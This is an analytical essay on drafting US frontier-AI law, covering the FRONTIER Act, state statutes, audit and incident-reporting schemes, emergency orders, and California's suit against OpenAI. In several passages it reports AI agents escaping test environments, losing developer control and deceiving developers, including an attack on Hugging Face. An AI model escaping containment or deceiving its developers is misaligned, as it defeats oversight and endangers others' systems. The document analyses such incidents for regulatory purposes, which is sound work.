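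The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court hearing the motor case today would probably choose whichever of the two definitions it thought more faithful to the statute. The department's view would count only as far as it persuaded the court. The department could still argue that Congress had implicitly let it define the term by telling it to set efficiency standards, but LawAI thinks this argument would be less likely to succeed than the *Chevron* argument was.

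*Loper Bright* matters much less where Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term. The FRONTIER Act does this for "substantial modification", so a court should respect a reasonable definition from the Under Secretary. But the bill's rulemaking section contains no such instruction for "loss of control". If the Under Secretary interpreted the phrase to cover every escape from a test environment, a developer could ask a court to read it more narrowly, as the motor manufacturers did with "small".

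### Major questions and nondelegation

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. In LawAI's example, Congress creates a licensing system and lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by "technical conditions". The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test when a new kind of AI reaches the frontier with little training compute. A court might hold that "technical conditions" did not clearly authorise such a large extension of licensing.

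Congress could respond by giving the agency very broad powers, but the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to hand over its power to legislate. In practice a statute has needed only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. LawAI warned that the Court might adopt a stricter test, but in June 2025 the Court kept the existing one when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

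A drafter can deal with all three doctrines in a short clause:

> The Under Secretary shall by rule define "frontier model", and may raise, lower or replace the compute threshold, including with a capability test. The definition shall cover the general-purpose models most able to contribute to catastrophic risk, taking account of training efficiency, evaluation results and the burden on small developers. The definition may include models trained with little computing power.

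The instruction to define the term addresses *Loper Bright*, and the purpose and list of factors supply an intelligible principle. The last sentence and the words "or replace" show that Congress intended the extension that LawAI's hypothetical court rejected. Still, no wording can guarantee how a court will rule. The clause also gives an unelected official considerable power over which companies the law covers. Congress could reduce concern about that power by requiring the official to report each change before it takes effect.

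### Notice and comment

Even an agency with clear authority usually has to follow a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, responds to them and publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. LawAI estimates that getting from the first notice to the final rule takes several months to several years. A White House office also reviews the most economically significant rules, and this review typically adds months.

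An agency can skip some rulemaking steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual waiting period for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute, for example by letting an agency issue a temporary rule and take comments afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the normal procedure but gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to issue three sets of rules, on safety frameworks, verifiers and modifications. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a commentary on the bill, doubts that this deadline is realistic. The bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions and gives it no funding or special power to hire experts. The June draft would have given similar work to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government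 scale. CAISI would also have written voluntary standards on AI security, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The Under Secretary would also have limited legitimacy, because the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint them, whereas the President appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. If the first rules were late or weak, developers would in practice keep setting most of the details themselves.

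### A threshold that can only rise

The EU AI Act authorises the European Commission to raise or lower the compute threshold and to add benchmarks as technology changes. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a change.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires the Under Secretary to choose levels that cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. A power only to increase thresholds cannot fully meet these criteria. Advances in efficiency are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let a developer match a model above the threshold with one trained on fewer than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary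 could identify the new model as dangerous in the two-yearly review, but only Congress could bring it under the act.

The restriction would let a small developer plan for years without worrying that an official would suddenly bring it under the law. It would also leave Congress to decide whether to extend the law to new companies, the kind of decision most likely to provoke a major questions challenge. But the bill already expects the Under Secretary to judge which activities present catastrophic risk, so it is odd to let the Under Secretary use that judgement only to release companies from the law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another commentary on the bill, recommends allowing reductions.

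Increases would also be slow, because a new threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final rule. If the rulemaking itself took a year, and training compute for leading models kept growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs would grow about eightfold in the meantime.

The text also leaves open whether the Under Secretary, after raising the threshold to 10^27, could lower it to 5 × 10^26. That would still be an increase on the figure in the statute, but a developer could argue that it was a reduction from the figure in force. Adding "but not below 10^26" to a general power to amend would settle the point.

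### Vague laws

A court can strike down a law if it is so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids or officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly to laws that carry criminal penalties or restrict speech.

Broad principles are easier to challenge as too vague than a compute threshold is. The FRONTIER Act makes it a crime to wilfully violate an emergency order, but the order must first name the model and describe the dangerous conduct "with reasonable particularity", so the company would know what to stop. The phrase "loss of control" is more open to challenge, since a developer could face a daily penalty for failing to report something it did not think the phrase covered. Agency rules that clarify such phrases would help the government defend them. A duty on a developer to follow its own framework would be harder to challenge, because the developer would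 have to argue that it did not understand what it had written.

### Duties to disclose

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government can fairly easily require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. Courts are much less likely to uphold a law that makes a company give opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech.

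A duty to publish a judgement on whether M poses a catastrophic risk is easier to attack than a duty to publish facts such as its training compute and test scores, because experts may disagree about the judgement. California could answer that the social media case concerned companies' views of other people's speech, whereas a risk assessment concerns the company's own product. A cautious drafter would require the developer to publish its test conditions and results but send its overall judgement only to the regulator. Keeping the judgement confidential would not remove the problem entirely, because in another 2024 case the same court objected to reports on online risks to children that companies would have given only to the state.

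A more recent case, over California's AB 2013, deals directly with AI developers. The law requires them to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling gives some support to disclosure duties, but it was preliminary, and summarizing training data requires less opinion than assessing catastrophic risk.

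### Outputs and weights as speech

If a model's answers are protected speech, a law requiring a filter on answers about pathogens needs a stronger justification than a law requiring that the model be tested. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling only on whether a lawsuit could proceed, was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The lawsuit concerned a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

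Developers have a serious counterargument based on a 2024 Supreme Court decision, which indicated that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show. A developer that trains M to answer in a particular way could claim to be making a similar editorial choice, and users could claim a right to receive the answers. But a test of whether M can design a virus doesn't forbid or require any answer to the public.

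Weights raise a different problem because publishing them resembles publishing a computer program. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that the government may have an interest in regulating what the code does. A developer who wanted to publish M's weights could argue that they deserve the same protection as source code. The government could cite its interest in regulating what the weights do, and add that nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code. But researchers do study published weights, so the comparison with source code partly holds.

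These arguments matter most for open-weight models, because a rule that delays or forbids publication stops a developer from sharing something it wants to share. A duty to protect weights from theft does not restrict any speech the developer wants to make.

### Where federal law would displace the states

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over this kind of preemption. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk.

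States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, provided they placed no substantive obligations on developers over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. They could also protect minors, set terms for their own purchases of AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

One duty can fall on both sides of this line. A state law might require any company that operates an AI system to report, within 72 hours, any malfunction that seriously injures someone. If a hospital runs M and a failure of M's safeguards seriously injures a patient, the state could probably enforce the duty against the hospital, because the hospital is a deployer. If the same failure occurred in M-Public, which the developer runs itself, the developer could argue that the state was regulating its incident reports, since the bill's list of preempted reports includes a "material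 failure of a safety mitigation". The state would reply that its law covered all operators and did not target developers.

The hospital might escape too if it fine-tuned M on its own records, because it would then have trained a model and could claim not to be "solely a deployer". For this clause, the bill defines a developer as an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, including for internal use, and it sets no compute threshold. A drafter could prevent this by excluding from the definition companies whose training uses less than a set amount of compute.

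The word "new" also makes it unclear which laws the clause covers. Rep. Trahan's office counts SB 53 among the clause's targets, but California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they already apply. The ban on states *enforcing* such laws suggests that existing laws are covered too. Deleting "new" would remove California's argument.

The clause also leaves a gap, because a state law forbidding the release of a model with unreasonable risk does not fit neatly into disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. A state might therefore lose its mild transparency law but keep the power to pass a much stricter ban on release. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole, and the courts would have to decide.

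Representative Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, argues for uniform standards rather than separate ones in each state (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office). Critics of the June draft wanted the states to keep leading (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner). So far the three state laws are similar enough that complying with all of them should not be much harder than complying with one. Uniformity would matter more if states began to define models or count compute differently.

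*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, whose author is not a lawyer, warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties as compelled speech, the preemption clause might survive, leaving neither federal nor state duties in force. The worry is reasonable because courts often preserve the rest of a statute when they strike down one part. Congress could address it by adding one sentence that ends preemption for any subject on which the federal duty is no longer in force.

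### Licensed certifiers

Private organisations could also write the standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several competing certifiers, each with its own technical standards. Ball drew much of the idea from work on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

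Under this plan, M's developer could choose whether to join. If it did, a certifier would audit it once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of M could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and other wrongful injuries. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew its certificate.

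Ball expects competition to produce better methods of supervision, including some that use AI. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission could revoke a certifier's licence. Every developer that certifier had approved would then lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but it may also make the commission reluctant to act. If three of the largest AI companies used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits.

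Victims would bear much of the cost of this bargain. Ball argues that lawsuits already serve victims poorly, because only about half of the money awarded reaches them, and that electricity and telephone companies have similar protection when customers misuse their services. But the plan doesn't compensate victims in any other way. As Ball suggests, a legislature could limit the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, the law might only presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and victims could try to prove otherwise.

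The protection would not have covered the incidents of 2026, because the developers were running the models themselves. In Ball's own example, a developer should remain liable if its model escapes a test environment and defrauds people online.

Ball's design avoids some of the difficulties of delegation because the commission would have no broad power to make rules. Developers would also join voluntarily, which weakens any complaint that private bodies were exercising government power. However, a developer could decline to join and face no new standards. The FRONTIER Act instead makes verification compulsory for the largest developers. It gives verifiers immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, but gives developers none.

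### A register of models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), which Hadfield wrote with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposes a simpler government scheme. Developers would register large models with the government and confidentially disclose information such as a model's size, training methods and known capabilities. The law could then forbid companies to deploy an unregistered model or buy services based on one.

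The FRONTIER Act's register lists companies, whereas Hadfield's would list models. With a register of models, the government would know that M and M-mini both exist and how they are related. Officials would also have a specific registration to suspend if they later found a danger. The government would not need to know in advance what makes a model safe, so it could start a register sooner than a system of detailed standards.

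The main difficulty is keeping the register current. Ball notes that developers update some models' weights almost weekly, and a new entry for each update would make the important changes hard to find. Developers could instead register a family of models once, then amend the entry when they retrain a model substantially, change who has access to it or publish its weights. The agency would need express authority to define "substantially".

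## Checking compliance and responding to unsafe models

A register would show the government which models exist, but someone would still have to check what their developers do. Suppose the framework for M says the developer will close any account after five dangerous requests. An examiner can check the logs to see whether the developer does this. The examiner can also assess whether closing an account is any use if the same person can open ten more. ARI calls the first kind of check compliance assurance and the second adequacy assurance.

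An examiner needs access and patience to judge compliance. Judging adequacy also means deciding how much risk the public should bear, so ARI would never delegate that judgment to a private company.

| Scheme | Checks compliance with the framework | Checks whether the framework is adequate | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Every year | No | Auditor hired by the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Every year | No | Auditor hired by the developer |
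| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Every year, and again in each verifier's report | At least every six months | Auditor, plus a licensed verifier chosen by the developer |
| ARI's proposal | Continuously | Continuously | Government, with private help on compliance later |

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with the act's whole section on frameworks and transparency. This includes checking whether the framework covers all ten required subjects and whether the developer has made misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

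The FRONTIER Act borrows much of this wording, but its auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. For a company in the middle tier, no outsider would check whether the framework met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Congress could fix this by copying the Illinois wording more closely.

The bill's licensed verifiers would judge both questions. After M's developer replied to a verifier's criticism, the verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on the reply. The Under Secretary would receive that opinion and could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. A verifier that no longer believed its earlier favourable finding would have to report this within seven days. The government would therefore know when a developer had declined good advice, even where it had no clear power to require the developer to follow it.

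In the first phase of ARI's plan, one group of government examiners would test models, and a standing team would examine each developer's practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. ARI wants both because tests can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and its developer did nothing, and inspectors can discover that a developer never ran the test. In the second phase, a private verifier chosen by the developer would examine each type of risk alongside the government, and in the third phase private verifiers would do most of the compliance work.

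### Independence, access and capacity

In Illinois, and for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. ARI's remedies include mandatory rotation and limits on staff moving between examiners and developers.

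The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers another reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so it would have an incentive to document the problems it finds.

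The bill's immunity for verifiers weakens this incentive. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners also do the same work, but thinks it should shrink as the public comes to rely on private verifiers. This is sensible, because a careless verifier should be liable if nobody else is checking.

The Illinois and U.S. House of Representatives texts use similar wording but give auditors different access. An Illinois auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, while the House text adds records, personnel and systems. In Illinois, M's auditor could demand the report of a safety test but might have to argue for an interview with the engineer who ran it. Under both texts, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These precautions are reasonable for secrets about weapons or security,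 but they could make checking thousands of transcripts very slow. The FRONTIER Act's rule for verifiers is better because it requires a verifier to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

ARI believes that no healthy market for verifiers exists yet. This is a serious problem under the FRONTIER Act, because a very large developer's duty to hire a verifier cannot begin until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. If writing the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence took another six months, the duty would begin about two years after the bill became law. If nobody qualified for a licence, it would never begin. ARI's proposal avoids this problem by having the government examine developers from the start, though that would require money and staff.

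Voluntary audits are due much sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

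The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards are ready, auditors can check a company's conduct only against its own policies. Even so, the audits could begin a year before those in Illinois and give companies and auditors some practice. The main weakness is that the commitment is voluntary, so a company can withdraw from it. Two weeks before the Accord, ARI (2026) and other groups raised this objection to earlier commitments in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to make audits mandatory and have the government set the standards.

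### Incident reports

Audits are scheduled, so a regulator also needs to hear about problems between them. Of the three state reporting deadlines, only California's 15-day one is in force in December 2026. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that these are much shorter. Illinois also copies California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

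But the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In Illinois, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 has the same limits. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so neither law would treat it as a reportable loss of control. It might still be reportable as deception of the developer, but only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

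The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of injury, which could greatly increase the number of incidents that must be reported. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If the models were above the compute threshold, the bill might have required a report on every incident, while the state laws might not have required any.

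A rule that covers every escape from a test environment could overwhelm officials with minor reports. It could instead require a few lines about an escape that the developer contained, and a full account whenever a model reaches someone else's systems. The short reports would still be useful, because a series of small escapes is a warning of a large one. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored such warnings in the weeks before the attack.

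The 72-hour reporting period can also start too late. Under both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, it begins when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. A developer that monitors its models badly will therefore get more time to report. A statute could instead start the period when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have known of the incident. Both laws also let members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have alerted the authorities itself.

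OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about incidents that their company has not reported or has understated. Illinois will forbid developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses a violation, or from using contracts to prevent the disclosure. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. These protections take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

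A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition excludes many people who might learn of a violation. A salesperson who learned that the company had given a customer an unfiltered version of M would probably have no protection under the act. The staff of an outside firm, such as the partner that built the faulty test environments for Anthropic, would probably have none either. A drafter could protect anyone who learns of a violation through their work, including contractors.

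The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. State whistleblower protections would probably survive it, because its preemption clause covers disclosures and reports made by a developer, and an employee who speaks out is not reporting on the developer's behalf. It would be safer for Congress to state in the Act that state protections still apply.

### Stopping a model without a statute

No American statute yet sets out when the federal government may stop a model after an audit or incident report reveals a serious danger. In 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless asked for limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and halted the publication of government evaluations. The president's executive order of 2 June 2026 could not make up for the missing statute, because an executive order can only direct agencies to use powers they already have.

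Officials have a reasonable argument for acting informally. A law takes years to pass, but a model can become dangerous in weeks. Officials may also have secret evidence that they cannot put in a public order, and a company may prefer a quiet request to a formal finding that its product is dangerous.

ARI objects that nobody outside the government knows the criteria. A developer can't tell what it would have to change to get a restriction lifted, and its competitors can't tell whether officials treat everyone alike. If a company complies with an informal request, there may be no decision for a court to review. Without published evaluations, outsiders also have less evidence for judging whether a restriction was justified or whether the government should have restricted another model. These objections apply even when officials are right about the danger.

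### Who decides, and for how long

Several proposals would replace informal pressure with a defined power.

| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's proposal | Senate draft, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials in offices named by the statute | Federal government |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm, with substantial evidence | The model is unsafe |
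| What they can stop | Development, release and internal use | Development, release and internal use | Release |
| Length | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for more | Not settled |
| Court review | The developer can sue after the final order | The government must go to court to extend the order | The developer can sue |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would begin by issuing a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. Normally the developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary would also pick the hearing officer.

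The Secretary could continue the suspension only by issuing a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would review whether the decision was lawful and reasoned, without deciding afresh whether M was dangerous. The order would normally stay in force during the challenge.

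M could therefore be off the market for up to 45 days before any court considered the evidence. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 69 days after Fable 5.1, so 45 days is a large part of a model's commercial life. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse and never issued a final one, a court could review the provisional order only on a constitutional claim. The bill limits repeated use of this tactic by requiring materially different facts for a second provisional order against the same activity.

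ARI puts the burden of going to court on the government. Under its proposal, an order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during a quick court review, but would lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period. This gives better protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but officials would have to assemble difficult technical evidence in three days, and a judge with no background in the subject would have to assess it soon afterwards.

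A drafter could keep the FRONTIER Act's detailed requirements for what an order must contain but require a court's approval after, say, ten days. Under those requirements, the order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to rescind it once the developer met them.

The bill also covers some ways a developer could evade an order. An order against M would apply to the developer's later fine-tuned versions and to any new model trained in substantial part on M's answers. It would also apply to M-mini if the developer began that model after receiving the order, but if M-mini already existed, the Secretary would have to name it. An order would not bind a third party who had already downloaded M's weights and was working independently.

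Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the section on emergency orders. This would answer much of ARI's complaint. But an official could give a different reason, such as a risk that is serious but not imminent. In practice, the limit also might not stop officials from simply asking a developer to restrict a model. The developer could ask a court to declare the request unlawful, but few companies would want to sue an administration whose goodwill they need.

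This clause could limit a power proposed in another bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu and others that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. If Congress passed both bills, the department could not use that power against an imminent catastrophic risk unless Lieu's bill expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's section.

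### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led talks on a separate bill. Its text had not appeared when Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described terms that Reuters had learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models. The senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

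That last power would be useful because the government could question a developer before an emergency. But a power to block releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since the model most involved was unreleased. The senators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and a power to block unsafe models depends heavily on who decides which are unsafe.

The talks had stalled by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

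### California's suit against OpenAI

There is no federal statute, and the most important attempt to make a developer change its testing is a lawsuit under much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as its legal bases on its first page, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it did not provide. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. On this theory, OpenAI's testing endangers everyone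 who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because the word "unlawful" in that law lets a plaintiff use it to enforce other statutes. But the older laws fit the facts more easily, since the state does not have to show that anyone was injured, that the event meets SB 53's definition of an incident, or that OpenAI broke its published framework.

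OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Pointing to other laboratories is a weak legal defence, since their failures don't excuse OpenAI's, but it is a better argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

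The state wants the court to end the alleged practices, make the two defendants surrender any profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would be $400,000 in total, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people deceived. For a million users, that would come to $2.5 billion per defendant, and a company can hardly plan for penalties that vary so widely with the counting method.

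### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, four non-profit groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, a much broader request than California's. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the day after the groups sued that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

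Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on that one statute. It challenges practices including developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. An organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to divert staff and resources.

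The remedy is the harder problem, because a judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would have to decide which models are too advanced, which research counts as self-improvement and what would justify lifting the freeze. Legislatures have spent years trying to answer these questions with compute thresholds and capability tests, and a judge has only the evidence and arguments the parties choose to present. A court is better placed to grant what California wants, because it can compare OpenAI's testing with what the company promised.

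### What a duty on models would add to liability law

Existing law needs no definition of a frontier model, it covers small developers as well as large ones, and courts can apply it to dangers that no legislator foresaw. The California case shows that a state can act within months of an incident without a new statute. If such cases made developers test more carefully, detailed rules would be less necessary.

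Suppose, though, that M's developer runs M in a test environment with an open internet connection, and by luck M never uses it. Nobody has suffered a loss, so nobody can sue for negligence. If the developer has made no public promises about its testing, it has not deceived anyone either. The state might allege a public nuisance, but it would first have to find out about the connection. Under a statute that required developers to contain a model until they had tested how readily it would do harm, the open connection would be a violation, and an auditor could find it.

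A statute can also provide evidence. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If the law required developers to test their models, keep the results and give examiners access to them, the records would exist before any dispute began. They would also help private victims, who otherwise have to prove what happened inside a company's computers.

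A statute can also make the penalty more predictable. Under the Illinois act, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so victims cannot recover damages under it.

New duties could weaken liability law if developers could use compliance as a defence. A developer could tell a jury that it had passed its yearly audit, and this would be relevant evidence of care. ARI would allow compliance as evidence but not as a defence, which is the better rule while auditors check only whether a company kept its own promises.

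California's suit could probably continue if the FRONTIER Act passed, because the bill preserves general state laws, but it is less certain which remedies the court could order. If the court required OpenAI to hire an outside auditor or report every future escape to the state, OpenAI could argue that this was a state "order" imposing a new obligation on an AI developer, which the bill forbids. Congress could prevent that argument by stating that this ban does not limit the remedies a court may grant under a general law.
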